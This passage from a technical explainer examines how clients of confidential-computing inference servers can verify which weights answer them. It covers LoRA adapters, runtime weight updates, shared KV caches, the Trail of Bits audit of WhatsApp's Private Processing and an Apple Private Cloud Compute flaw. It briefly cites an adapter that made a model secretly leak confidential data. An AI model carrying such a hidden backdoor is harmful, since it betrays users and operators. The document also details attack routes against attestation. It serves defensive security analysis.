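To prevent this, the measured loader has to reject B, for example by checking a hash. NVIDIA treats this as a separate requirement, and its *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists a model file's digest and its signature or provenance alongside the encryption method. NVIDIA also acknowledges that the design does not protect against a malicious VM image from the model's provider or against vulnerable inference code inside the VM.

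The loader could instead rely on authenticated encryption and refuse any file that does not decrypt under the released key. This shows only that the file came from someone with the key. The usual methods use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so any machine that can read A can also produce a copy of B that the loader will accept. An intruder who stole the key from one VM could encrypt B for all the others. A signature avoids this because the VM needs only the public key to check it, and that key cannot be used to sign.

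Key release also makes it harder to withdraw a model. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* provides for retiring old keys and for an emergency stop on key release, but both affect only VMs that request a key afterward. A VM that already has the key also has the decrypted weights in memory, and can keep serving the withdrawn model until someone shuts it down. Meta's clients would start rejecting such a model within about a day. To get a similar limit from key release, the provider would need measured software that requests the key again at intervals and erases the weights if the broker refuses.

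## Adapters and weight updates on a running server

The approvals described so far apply when a server loads a weight file. A running inference engine can also change its model without a restart. It can add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves, or overwrite the base weights in GPU memory. Neither changes the base model's files, so their hash stays the same and dm-verity reports no error.

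### How an adapter changes the model

Most adapters use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a cheaper way to fine-tune large language models. Such a model consists mostly of large matrices, each of which the engine multiplies by an input vector *x*. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix *W*₀. LoRA leaves *W*₀ alone, trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*, and adds their scaled product:

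output = *W*₀·*x* + (α/*r*)·*B*·*A*·*x*

(These are the standard names for the matrices and are unrelated to models A and B in the earlier examples.) If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is small, and the constant α scales the adapter's effect. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the storage for each fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB.

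A model with a single small matrix shows the effect. Suppose its two outputs are scores for "approve" and "refuse", and it gives whichever answer scores higher. *W*₀ has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the input is *x* = (1, 1). Without an adapter, the output is

*W*₀·*x* = (2, 1)

and the model approves. Now add an adapter with *r* = 1 and α = 2, where *A* is the row (1, 0) and *B* is the column (−0.5, 0.5). Then

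*A*·*x* = 1

(α/*r*)·*B*·*A*·*x* = 2 · (−0.5, 0.5) = (−1, 1)

output = (2, 1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 2)

and the model refuses. It behaves exactly like a model whose matrix is

*W*₀ + (α/*r*)·*B*·*A*, with the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1)

These are the effective weights. The base file still contains (2, 0) and (0, 1), so its hash is the same whether the server applies this adapter, another one or none.

A hash of only *A* and *B* would not identify the effective weights either. If the scale α is 0, the same two matrices have no effect and the model approves again. The scale is usually in a separate configuration file, so a verifier needs a hash that covers both the matrices and that file.

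An engine can merge an adapter by computing the effective weights once and storing them in place of *W*₀. It can later subtract the adapter to get *W*₀ back. Alternatively, it can keep *A* and *B* separate and do the extra multiplication for each prompt. A hash of the weights in GPU memory would reveal a merged adapter, but it would miss a separate one if it covered only the base weights, which stay unchanged. Servers with many adapters generally keep them separate so that one batch of prompts can use several. *LoRA Serving* describes this for SGLang, another widely used inference engine.

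An adapter's small size does not limit the harm it can do. In September 2026, Red Hat reproduced a demonstration in which a 35 MB adapter made a harmless open model secretly leak confidential data.

### Loading adapters into a running engine

vLLM can load adapters at start-up from names and paths in the command that starts it. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* also explains how to load them at runtime. The operator sets the environment variable *VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING* to *True*. A program can then send the server an adapter's name and path, and vLLM adds the adapter without restarting. Another request removes it. With the option *load_inplace*, vLLM replaces an adapter's weights and keeps the old name. Clients choose an adapter by putting its name in the *model* field of a request, where they would otherwise put the name of the base model.

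When a request names an adapter that vLLM has not loaded, a plugin can automatically look for it in a local directory or on Hugging Face and load it if possible. For Hugging Face, the operator supplies a list of permitted repositories. If the list does not pin each repository to a specific version, whoever controls a repository can change what the server loads next.

vLLM's documentation warns that loading adapters at runtime carries security risks and should not be used in production outside "an isolated, fully trusted environment". It also notes that the endpoints for loading and unloading adapters "can alter model behavior". If the operator sets an API key, it protects these endpoints, but the same key is used for ordinary completion requests. A customer with the key could therefore load an adapter unless something in front of vLLM blocks the request. The documentation advises operators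 not to rely on the key alone.

In some other software, runtime loading is a normal feature. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* presents it as a way to save money in production and requires the vLLM setting to be on. NVIDIA's serving system Dynamo can fetch adapters from local files, cloud storage or Hugging Face while its workers run, according to the company's *LoRA Adapters*. Red Hat, however, advises operators to leave the setting off and load approved adapters, identified by their hashes, at start-up.

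Memory encryption alone doesn't make a confidential VM fully trusted, because the operator can still send it requests over the network like anyone else. If the measured software accepts requests to load adapters, the operator can change the model without changing the launch measurement.

Because the setting is an environment variable, an operator can put it in the measured configuration. A verifier can then confirm that the setting is off and that the start-up command loads only adapters with known hashes.

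The rest of that command matters too, because one vLLM option restricts adapters to certain matrices of the model. The same adapter file can therefore have its full effect on one server and only part of it on another. Adapters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, come in two file layouts. In one mode, vLLM relies on whoever loads the adapter to declare the right layout. If the declaration is wrong, vLLM puts the adapter's weights in the wrong places and produces garbage without reporting an error. The adapter's hash would be correct under either the matrix restriction or the wrong layout declaration.

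### Replacing the base weights

Some interfaces replace the base weights themselves. Developers built them for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a program scores them, and a trainer uses the scores to adjust the weights. An inference engine generates the answers, so it needs the new weights after each training step, and restarting it every time would be slow. Training frameworks used to come with their own extensions for this. In May 2026, vLLM (2026) announced a standard interface to replace these extensions.

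vLLM's *Weight Transfer* divides an update into four phases:

1. **Initialise.** The sender and the engine set up a connection. This happens once.
2. **Start.** The engine prepares for new weights.
3. **Update.** The sender transfers the weights, in one or more batches.
4. **Finish.** The engine completes the update and can record a version label.

The weights usually travel from one GPU to another without passing through a disk. The protocol is documented for any program to use, so the sender doesn't have to be a trainer. vLLM's developers have a test tool that pushes an ordinary Hugging Face checkpoint into a running server, and an operator could do the same. The new weights have to fit the matrices already in memory, so this route is better suited to changing the model's behaviour than to saving money by running a smaller model.

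SGLang can update weights from files on disk, from memory that the trainer and engine share, or over a network connection from separate training machines. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a design in which the trainer sends new weights directly to each SGLang engine. SGLang's documentation treats such direct writes as bypassing the engine's own loading code. A loader that hashes everything it loads, or extends a runtime register first, would therefore not measure these weights.

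| Interface | What it can change | What enables it |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM adapter loading | Adds, replaces or removes adapters | *VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING* |
| vLLM weight transfer over HTTP | Replaces base weights | *VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1* |
| SGLang weight updates | Replaces base weights | An administrator key |
| NVIDIA Dynamo adapter loading | Adds or removes adapters | *DYN_LORA_ENABLED* and *DYN_SYSTEM_ENABLED* |

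A server that only answers customers has little need for weight updates. SGLang rejects them unless the operator has configured an administrator key, and the ordinary API key is not enough. If the measured configuration contains no administrator key and the server cannot get one any other way, a verifier can conclude that SGLang will reject weight updates.

The version labels cannot replace a hash. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* explains that the caller chooses them and that vLLM does not check them. One request changes only the label, and an operator could also change the weights without updating it. A successful health check does not show that the model is intact either. If an update fails partway, vLLM is left with a partly reloaded model, but the health check still returns the normal status code.

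#### One answer from two sets of weights

These interfaces also complicate the question of which model produced an answer. In one mode, vLLM pauses a request during an update and then continues it. The tokens before the pause come from the old weights and the tokens after it from the new ones. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens and the update comes after the first 120. On request, vLLM returns a list like this:

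- tokens 0 to 119: version 7
- tokens 120 to 299: version 8

If a server updates its model from version 7 to version 8 while generating an answer, no single hash describes the model that produced the answer. An attestation report from before the update would correctly identify version 7, and one from afterwards would correctly identify version 8.

Even the later tokens may depend partly on version 7. As an engine processes a prompt and generates an answer, it stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. If vLLM keeps the cache during the update, version 8 continues from results that version 7 computed. vLLM can clear the cache instead, and SGLang does so by default. SGLang can also report which version processed each token of the prompt.

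Labels are enough for training, because the trainer and engine belong to the same organisation. If a client doesn't trust the operator, measured code would have to hash the weights at each update and derive the label from the hash.

### A server that two parties check

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, November 2026) examines a server with one adapter in detail. A client has confidential prompts, and a specialist company owns a private adapter. An untrusted cloud operator provides the TDX machine, network, storage and a public base model. The client and the adapter's owner must not see each other's data, and each wants to check the machine before sending it anything secret.

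They check it separately, over separate encrypted connections. Each sends a fresh 32-byte challenge, and the server fills the free field of its attestation report with

SHA-512( protocol version, challenge, connection key, session, role, workload, hash of event log )

The result exactly fills the field. The role identifies whether the report is for the client or the owner, so neither can receive a report meant for the other. Each party then checks that the report is genuine, the platform has current security updates, the measurements match approved software, and the field's contents are correct. If any check fails, that party sends nothing.

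After both sides have approved the machine, the service starts up in this order:

1. The owner sends the adapter's decryption key.
2. The service decrypts the adapter in protected memory and checks its identifier and SHA-256 hash.
3. It checks the shapes, types, rank and scale of the adapter's matrices.
4. It attaches the adapter to the base model and reports that it is ready.
5. The client sends prompts.

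#### Loading the same bytes

To prevent a swap before loading, the loader reads each file into protected memory, hashes it there, and passes those same bytes to the engine. With *b* for the bytes and *h* for the approved hash, it enforces both

hash(*b*) = *h*

and

bytes the engine receives = *b*

A loader that reads the file twice meets only the first condition. The rule covers the base weights, the decrypted adapter, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which converts text into the model's numerical input. If the host replaced the tokenizer, the genuine weights would receive a different prompt from the one the client sent.

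In tests on a local machine, the receiver was sent adapter packages with a wrong identifier, hash, key or size. It rejected all four for each of the three models before reporting that it was ready. These tests confirm that the checks work on simple mismatches, but they don't cover attacks on the code that does the checking.

#### Checking that the adapter has an effect

An adapter can load correctly, with all hashes matching, and still have no effect on the model's answers, for example if the engine applies it with a scale of zero. The study's adapters have α = 32 and *r* = 16, so the scale should be 2, and the loader checks this before attaching the adapter.

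A separate experiment ran the 4B and 8B models (roughly four and eight billion parameters) with the adapter on, with it off, and with it attached at a scale of zero. Turning the adapter on changed the answers. At a scale of zero, the answers matched those without an adapter, token for token. This supports the claim that the adapter works when the scale is right, but the experiment used only two prompts and ran outside the TDX machine. The production service does not repeat the experiment at each start, so the owner relies on the structural checks and on having reviewed the code.

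#### Results on the TDX machine

The protected service and an unprotected process on the same machine, using the same model and adapter, produced identical output on all 400 dialogue tasks for each of the three models. Their output also matched on every item in two summarisation tests, with 100 and 32 items. This shows that the protective layers do not change the computation. Independent evidence of which weights the service loaded comes from the hash checks, not from this comparison, since both processes used the same weights.

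Requests to the protected service took 6.3% longer on average over 12 boots of the smallest model. Nearly all of the extra time was spent outside the process that runs the model. On a larger machine, the delay was about a quarter of a second for every model, which added 14% to a typical request for the smallest model and less than 3% for the largest.

Before a test of the 8B model, an automatic update unexpectedly changed three entries in the boot loader's log. The hardware's security status was still up to date, but the verifier detected the changes and rejected the machine before the owner's key was released. The system worked as intended, but with two verifiers, both parties have to agree on each such change.

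The biggest drawback is speed, because the whole model runs on the processor, inside the TDX machine. The 8B model generated 1.98 tokens per second there, while an NVIDIA H20 GPU in confidential mode generated 72.45, about 37 times as many. A typical answer took 15 seconds on the processor and 0.4 seconds on the GPU. The processor is fast enough for work that can wait, such as writing up meeting minutes, but not for conversation with a model of this size.

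The GPU test checked the device's own report but did not include the two-party release of secrets, so the study has not demonstrated its loading method on a GPU. One difficulty is that engines may rearrange weights for the GPU, as SGLang does when it converts some quantized weights to a different layout after loading. The converted bytes in GPU memory no longer hash to the published value, even when nobody has tampered with them. A verifier would have to trust the measured code that does the conversion, or have a second reference hash for the converted weights.

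Another limit, which better hardware would not remove, is that the client cannot inspect the approved adapter for hidden behaviour like that in the 35 MB demonstration. As with Meta's private models, the client can only verify that the service uses the approved adapter.

### Many adapters on one server

In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, each machine has one base model and one adapter, so a client who has verified the machine knows which model will answer. Commercial operators have a strong reason to share a base model among many adapters, because it saves storage. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 would take up 35 TB as full copies but only 354 GB as one base model with 100 adapters. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), companies now run thousands of adapters on a shared base.

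A client of such a server needs to know which models the server may run, which one handled the request, and whether other customers' adapters could have affected the answer.

**The approved set** has to consist of combinations of base model and adapter, because an adapter tested on one version of a base model may behave differently on the next. Three versions of the base and 1,000 adapters make 3,000 possible pairs, of which perhaps only 1,000 have been tested. Each entry should therefore identify the base model, the adapter and the settings that determine how the engine applies it. The loader can then check the combination against a list, a signature or a transparency log.

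The check also has to cover reloads. When GPU memory is full, an engine removes idle adapters and reloads them later. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes servers that admit a request only if its adapter is already in GPU memory or there is room to load it. One adapter might be loaded many times a day. The server must either check the adapter each time the engine reads it from the host's disk, or keep a verified copy in the VM's own memory and reload it from there.

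It is harder to establish **which adapter the server uses for each request**, because clients refer to adapters by name. SGLang uses the form *model:adapter-name*, and vLLM and Dynamo take the adapter name in the *model* field. Suppose a client checks at 10:00 that the name *legal-v2* refers to an adapter with the right hash. At 10:05 the operator replaces the adapter in place. At 10:06 the client sends a prompt to *legal-v2*, and the server uses the new adapter.

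A log of each load would record the replacement, but if two adapters are in memory at once, the log does not show which one handled the prompt. Measured code therefore has to look up the adapter by name when the request arrives, keep that adapter in place until the answer is complete, and include the adapter's hash in any evidence attached to the answer.

The model name in a request may not fully describe what serves it. For models that handle audio, vLLM lets the operator register a default adapter, which the engine applies whenever a prompt contains audio. A client who requests the base model and sends audio therefore gets the base model with an adapter.

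### When one adapter's cache reaches another

Separation between tenants, the customers who share a server, depends heavily on the KV cache. If many prompts begin with the same text, an engine can process that text once and reuse the cached results. Those results depend on the weights, so results from one adapter are wrong for another. vLLM's own cache keeps adapters apart, but many operators add a second cache that several servers share. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* that this second cache often fails to keep adapters apart.

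They examined three components that connect vLLM to shared caches. All three look up an entry by the text's tokens, the model's name and a few technical details, but not by the adapter or the version of the weights. If a server using adapter X stores the results for a prompt, a server using adapter Y can retrieve them and continue from there. The answer then comes partly from X and partly from Y, even though nobody has attacked anything, both adapters are genuine, and the engine reports no error.

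To measure the harm, Song and colleagues trained pairs of adapters or models to label reviews in opposite ways, then let one fill the cache and tested the other. They also tried caches that stored numbers in an incompatible format.

| What differed | Task | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the other's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 100 short reviews | 94% | 64% |
| Adapter | 200 film reviews | 94.5% | 71.5% |
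| Weight version, 0.5B model | 300 reviews | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Weight version, 32B model | 300 reviews | 95.7% | 94.3% (not significant) |
| Number format in the cache | Reasoning | 94% | 0% |

Adapters with opposite training make the damage large and easy to measure, but ordinary adapters may interfere much less. When a base model filled the cache for its instruction-tuned version, accuracy stayed at 94%. Even when accuracy doesn't fall, the answers can still depend on weights the client did not choose. In another test, taking about a quarter of the prompt's results from the wrong source reduced accuracy from 92% to 76%.

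How often this happens depends on how the operator distributes requests. In tests built to find the extremes, between 1.5% and 83.5% of requests used results from the wrong configuration. Newly started servers are the most at risk, because their own caches are empty. When a new server joined during a model update, all 100 of its requests used results from the old version, and its accuracy was 73% instead of 92%.

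Song and colleagues state the missing requirement as a rule. Write KV(*x*, *c*) for the results of processing text *x* under configuration *c*, and Key(*x*, *c*) for the value under which the cache stores them. Then

KV(*x*, *c*₁) ≠ KV(*x*, *c*₂) ⇒ Key(*x*, *c*₁) ≠ Key(*x*, *c*₂)

If two configurations produce different results, the cache must store the results separately. Tenants who are not allowed to share also need separate cache keys, even if their results would be identical. Otherwise, an attacker can time the server's responses to find out whether another tenant has already sent a certain prompt. The attack identified the right prompt among 100 candidates 93% of the time.

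Adding the adapter's name to the cache key only partly fixes the problem. SGLang 0.5.20 adds an identifier based on the adapter's name and path to the key. When Song and colleagues replaced an adapter's weights in place, the identifier stayed the same, and the new adapter received the old one's cached results for all 5,376 tokens of the shared text. Dynamo also includes the adapter's name in its cache hashes, so it could have the same problem if an operator reuses a name.

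Their solution for SGLang uses a hash of the adapter's contents and its important settings, so replaced weights always get a new key. Hashing a 40 MB adapter took about a second the first time, and lookups were not measurably slower. The cache grows because it can no longer merge entries that only look the same. With four configurations, it went from 214 MB to 856 MB. Their version for vLLM still identifies adapters by name, so it would not detect a replacement in place.

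A verifier can't tell from the hashes of the base model and adapter whether a server shares a cache in this way, so the measured configuration has to show either that no cache is shared or that the cache keys cover the adapter's contents, the version of the base weights and the tenant. A tenant who doesn't want to rely on this can ask for a separate VM with a single adapter, but the operator then has to keep another full copy of the base model in memory.

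## Inputs that escape measurement, and machines closed to change

A server can check every block of its weights, reject unapproved adapters and disable weight updates, yet still answer with the wrong model. The software that enforces these rules also reads configuration files, network settings and hardware descriptions at startup, many of which the host supplies. If one of these inputs can change what the software does, the host may be able to bypass the rules without changing the launch measurement.

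An unmeasured input is anything the measured software reads that can change what the software does but is not covered by the attestation report. Prompts fit this definition, but they are supposed to change the answer. The dangerous inputs are those that can change which code runs or which weights the engine uses.

### Why one such input is enough

Write *m* for everything the report covers and *u* for everything else that the host or operator can supply. The weights that answer a prompt may depend on both, so call them *g*(*m*, *u*). The client knows only *m*, so it can conclude that model A answers only if

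*g*(*m*, *u*) = A for every *u* with which the server answers at all

The generic loader fails this test because *u* includes the contents of the disk. With dm-verity and a measured root hash, a disk containing B causes a read error and the server gives no answer, so the disk can no longer lead to B. But the condition also covers every other input. The host chooses *u*, so a single value that leads to B is enough to fail the test, even if no honest operator would use it. Testing the server with ordinary settings reveals little, because those settings lead to A.

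Inputs that can bring in new code do the most damage. If a measured program runs as root and a setting makes it load an extra library from a disk that the host supplies, the library has full privileges inside the VM. A's root hash is still in the launch measurement, so the commitment to A's weights remains valid, and dm-verity still checks A's disk. But the library can make the engine read B from somewhere else and use it to produce the answer.

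An honest event log fails for a similar reason. The argument that a log is complete holds only if a running program records everything new before it enters the machine. But a program that loads a library because of a setting may record nothing. The library can then add A's hash to the register while B loads, and the verifier's replay succeeds.

Some inputs can change the engine's behavior without any new code. In vLLM, for example, environment variables enable adapter loading and weight transfer. If the host could add one of these variables to the engine's environment, the unmodified engine would accept updates that the measured configuration was meant to forbid.

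### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta hired Trail of Bits to review Private Processing before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with access to source code and deployed machines. They also ran the VMs under modified hypervisors and with altered data disks and initial RAM disks, as a hostile host would. They reported 28 issues, eight of high severity. By the final report in August 2025, Meta had resolved 16 and partly resolved four. The eight still open were all of low or informational severity.

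These findings bear most directly on which code or weights a VM uses:

| Finding | Severity | Status in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A settings file from the host could make the VM run other code | High | Resolved |
| Hardware tables from the host could change the VM's memory | High | Resolved |
| The VMs did not check the GPU's attestation report | High | Resolved |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the VM images from source | High | Partly resolved |
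| The host could reach the VM through I/O ports it did not need | Medium | Resolved |
| The service started even if a model failed its check | Low | Resolved |
| A model's hash did not cover its file names | Low | Open |
| The model format could contain code | Informational | Resolved |

#### Settings read after measurement

The host gave each VM a disk image containing configuration files, certificates and proofs from the transparency log. Software in the VM copied specified files from the image into the main file system. One of these files set environment variables for a service that started as root, and certain variables make Linux load an extra library into a program. Nothing measured or validated the disk image, so a Meta engineer with access to the host could have run code inside the VM while clients still saw a valid attestation report.

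Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables from this file, so the host can no longer add its own. The host still chooses the values, but each can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. Without slashes, a value cannot contain a full file path.

The affected services carried monitoring data and similar traffic, not the model, but the same weakness in an engine's settings would be just as serious. The fixed set of names probably matters more than the rule about characters, because the value that turns on vLLM's weight transfer is 1, which would pass any check on characters.

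Trail of Bits also found that the script copying these files mishandled unusual file names and could put a file where the developers had not intended. This didn't lead to a takeover at the time, but a small change to the list of files could have made one possible. Meta rewrote the script.

#### Hardware tables

An operating system reads ACPI tables to identify the machine's hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the kernel runs while setting up each device. In a VM, the hypervisor supplies the tables. They are not part of the VM's initial memory, so the launch digest does not cover them.

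To confirm the danger, the auditors supplied a table for a nonexistent device, and its set-up program wrote a value they had chosen into the VM's memory. The processor prevents the host from writing there directly, but it did not block this write because the VM's own kernel made it, following the host's instructions.

Meta replaced its boot loader with one based on Stage0, firmware from the open-source Project Oak. The launch digest now covers the expected hash of the tables, and the boot loader checks the host's tables against it. This works like the table of kernel hashes in measured direct boot. However, giving the VM different virtual hardware may require a new measurement.

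Reviewers can't tell from a hash what the tables do, so Trail of Bits recommended publishing the tables themselves and the QEMU command that generates them. The interface that delivered the tables could also pass other data from the host into the VM's memory. Meta's kernel now allows access only to I/O ports on an approved list.

#### Models that can run code

Meta's servers loaded model weights from pickle files, a Python format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file can execute code stored in it. PyTorch has an option that restricts loading to weights, but the production system did not use it.

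Meta already put the hashes of its model files in the transparency log, so the files were measured, but a hash that everyone took to identify data could identify a program. Code is easier to hide from reviewers in a model file than in source code. A model file that contains code also breaks an assumption behind event logs, that weights are data and cannot interfere with the software that records them.

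Trail of Bits rated this finding as informational, with a high difficulty of exploitation. Meta resolved it by moving from PyTorch's loader to vLLM, which, according to the audit, does not load models from pickle files.

#### Names that the hash leaves out

The finding on file names is the one most relevant to a swap of models, and it stayed open. Meta's software computed the hash of a private model package by hashing each file, putting those hashes in alphabetical order of file name, and hashing the result. For two files:

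package hash = SHA-256( SHA-256(file 1) || SHA-256(file 2) )

The file names affect the order but are not hashed. Renaming the files without changing their order leaves the package hash the same, even though the server uses the names to decide which file to load.

In the auditors' example, an insider adds a malicious file to a package of genuine weights and gives it a name that the server ignores. Reviewers pay the file little attention. In production, the insider renames the files so that the server loads the malicious one as a model, and code in that file takes over the VM.

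Meta responded that private packages cannot bring unmeasured code into the VM, and that code review and access controls further limit the attack. Abandoning pickle files blocks the auditors' version of the attack, but swapping models requires no code. If the ignored file contained B's weights in a safe format, renaming could make the server load B under a hash that reviewers associate with A. The insider would still have to get B into the logged package, where a careful reviewer could find it.

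The audit's executive summary counts this issue as resolved, but the detailed fix review lists it as unresolved. Trail of Bits recommended packing each directory into one archive and hashing that, so the hash covers the names.

#### A check that stopped nothing

Software in the VM checked each private package against its proof from the log. When the auditors altered a package, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service still started. The configuration scheduled the check before the service but didn't require the check to succeed. A setting that should have required this had no effect because Meta's image-building tool ignored that part of the file. Meta fixed the dependency, and tests confirmed that a failed check now prevents the service from starting.

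Someone reading the measured software could easily have missed this, because the check was there and ran correctly. Tests with deliberately wrong inputs would have caught it. Trail of Bits says the same of many of its findings in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, and warns that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability".

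Measuring a component also does little good if nobody can examine it. The auditors describe an insider who modifies the firmware so that it compares only the first four bytes of each boot file's hash instead of all 32. The launch measurement covers this firmware and Meta logs it as usual, but finding another file that matches four bytes takes only about

2³² ≈ 4.3 billion attempts

which is within reach of an ordinary computer. At the time, Meta's staff compiled the firmware by hand. Meta has since automated its builds and tied the results to source code under version control, but in August 2025 outsiders still could not rebuild the complete images and compare them.

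### A file left behind at start-up

Apple's Private Cloud Compute has stricter rules about code than most services, but it still had an unmeasured input. It handles requests that are too demanding for an Apple device to process itself. Its servers, called nodes, have so far mostly been Apple's own hardware rather than confidential VMs, but they follow the same principle: a device sends a request only to nodes whose attested software appears in a public log.

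Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design in which each node runs only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list, and nobody can change or extend it while the node runs. This restriction also prevents programs from compiling new code as they run. Model files get the same integrity protection as the operating system's sealed volume, so an administrator cannot simply replace them.

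In 2026 Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, showed that files other than code and models could change what a node did. His own account, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), traces the flaw, CVE-2026-20685, to *darwin-init*, the first ordinary program to run when a node starts. Running as root, it fetches the node's configuration, downloads signed bundles of code and data, unpacks and installs them, then restarts everything above the kernel to bring up the normal services.

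When *darwin-init* unpacked certain archives, it did not check the paths of the files inside, so an archive could place files outside its own directory. Two safeguards could have prevented this, but neither did:

- A function was supposed to validate the configuration of each bundle. In the source code that Apple published, it was empty.
- The configuration could include a SHA-256 hash for each bundle, but the hash was optional. An attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

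The misplaced files ended up on the node's writable data volume. Apple designed that volume to lose its contents at every full restart, because the Secure Enclave generates new encryption keys each time. But *darwin-init* restarts only the software above the kernel, so the files survived.

One of Apple's logging services started whenever a configuration file was present on the data volume. Selmanaj supplied one and redirected the node's logs to his own server. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the logs contained app identifiers, request identifiers, response times and token counts, which reveal the length of a prompt.

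#### What attestation covered

Cyber Security News reports that Apple's attestation confirmed the approved software and installed bundles. It did not measure files on the data volume, even though some influenced how services behaved. A modified node could therefore look identical to a clean one.

The attack did not require breaking the rule on code, because every program on the modified node was Apple's own, including the logging service that sent the data out. In the notation above, *m* was correct and the attacker changed only *u*. The rule fixes the set of programs after start-up, but their behavior still depends on what they read.

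The demonstration leaked metadata but did not replace a model. Apple protects model files separately, which would have made a replacement harder. Selmanaj worked only in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, a VM that lets researchers boot genuine node software. He showed that the software had the flaw, but not how an attacker would get a malicious configuration onto a production node.

Amir (2026) reported in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* that Apple paid him $150,000 for the finding. MITRE's official vulnerability record (2026) gives a score of 6.5 out of 10, assigned by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It rates the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as none. The integrity rating is hard to reconcile with an attacker who can write files as root, though it fits the leak Apple described.

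Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 by checking paths properly. The record includes no change to attestation. Measuring the whole data volume wouldn't be practical, because services constantly write to it and so change its hash. The more promising approach is to ensure that no program takes its instructions from that volume.

### What a closed image leaves out

A closed image is a measured system image that offers no way to add or change code, weights or security settings after start-up. It supports the fourth of the five premises, that nothing unmeasured changes later, by removing the ordinary tools for making such changes. It also makes review easier, because without a shell in the image, a reviewer can concentrate on the remaining inputs and doesn't have to consider everything an administrator might type.

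| What the image leaves out | What it could otherwise allow |
|---|---|
| Remote shells and console logins | An administrator stops the engine and starts it with B |
| Debugging tools | Someone edits the engine's memory while it runs |
| Loading of kernel modules | New code gains control of the kernel, and with it the event log |
| Kernel replacement | A different kernel takes over without a new launch measurement |
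| Writable program files | The engine's own code changes before its next restart |
| Weight-update interfaces | The operator replaces weights or adds adapters by request |

Apple leaves remote shells and interactive debugging out of its nodes, even though its rule on code would stop an administrator from loading new programs. It argues that such open-ended access gives an attacker too many ways in. Nodes also cannot enter the developer mode that other Apple devices offer.

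A confidential VM can also be debugged from outside its image. On AMD machines, the VM's policy can allow the host to debug it, which gives the host access to the VM's memory even if the image contains no debugging tools. The attestation report includes this policy, so a client has to check it, as WhatsApp's does.

Kernel modules are a risk even when the measurement covers them, because the host can imitate a device and send input to its driver. Trail of Bits suggested analysing the kernel's source code for drivers that read such input. In Meta's kernel, this revealed a driver for a PCI network switch that the VM did not seem to need. A hostile host could have attached a fake switch to the running VM and probed the driver for flaws. The auditors recommended removing such drivers and giving the kernel a list of permitted devices, as Intel does in its version of Linux for TDX.

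**Kernel replacement** is easy to overlook. Linux's *kexec* feature starts a new kernel directly from the running one. Operators use it for fast restarts and for saving data after a crash. On a confidential VM, the new kernel would inherit the old one's launch digest, because the hardware does not measure the VM again. A closed image therefore has to disable *kexec*.

**Writable program files.** A read-only file system protected by dm-verity keeps the installed programs unchanged. The VM still needs some writable space, and Linux can refuse to run programs from there. That restriction works poorly for Python, in which much of vLLM is written, because Linux treats a Python script as a data file that the approved interpreter reads. The image has to ensure that the interpreter loads scripts only from the read-only file system, or a file in a temporary directory could change the engine.

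Apple's ban on compiling code at runtime would also be hard to copy on a typical GPU server, because inference engines often compile GPU programs for a particular model when they start. An operator could compile these programs in advance and include them in the measured image, but would then have to rebuild them for each model and type of GPU.

#### Absent or only switched off

Disabling a feature protects a system less than removing it. Apple's logging service stayed idle until a file appeared, and vLLM's adapter loading is off until a variable changes. In both cases the measured image contains everything an attacker needs except one setting, so security depends on keeping attackers from changing that setting.

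If the engine has no code for updating weights, no setting can enable updates. But removing the code means maintaining a modified version of vLLM and rechecking it with every release. Most operators will probably keep the standard engine and protect its settings, which makes it more important for the measurement to cover the complete configuration.

Closing the image also doesn't fix flaws in the software that remains. An attacker who can corrupt the engine's memory with a malformed prompt doesn't need a shell or a kernel module. Apple tries to contain such attacks by writing the layers that control inference in Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors, and by isolating initial request processing in separate address spaces. It also periodically replaces the address spaces that handle user data. These measures limit how far an intruder gets, but they can't show that no intrusion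 occurred.

### The price of a closed image

**Updates** are slower because nobody can patch a running machine. Every fix means a new image and a restart, after which the server has to load its weights again. Suppose an operator has 60 servers, each restart takes ten minutes, and the operator can spare five servers at a time. The update then takes

60 / 5 × 10 minutes = 2 hours

For those two hours, clients have to accept both the old measurement and the new one, or the operator loses most of its capacity. If the update fixes a security flaw, clients that accept both measurements still accept the flawed image.

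An expiry date limits how long an old image stays usable, but it forces the operator to keep releasing or re-approving images. After the auditors found that approvals in WhatsApp's system never expired, Meta set a three-week limit for VM images. Trail of Bits advised shortening it where possible.

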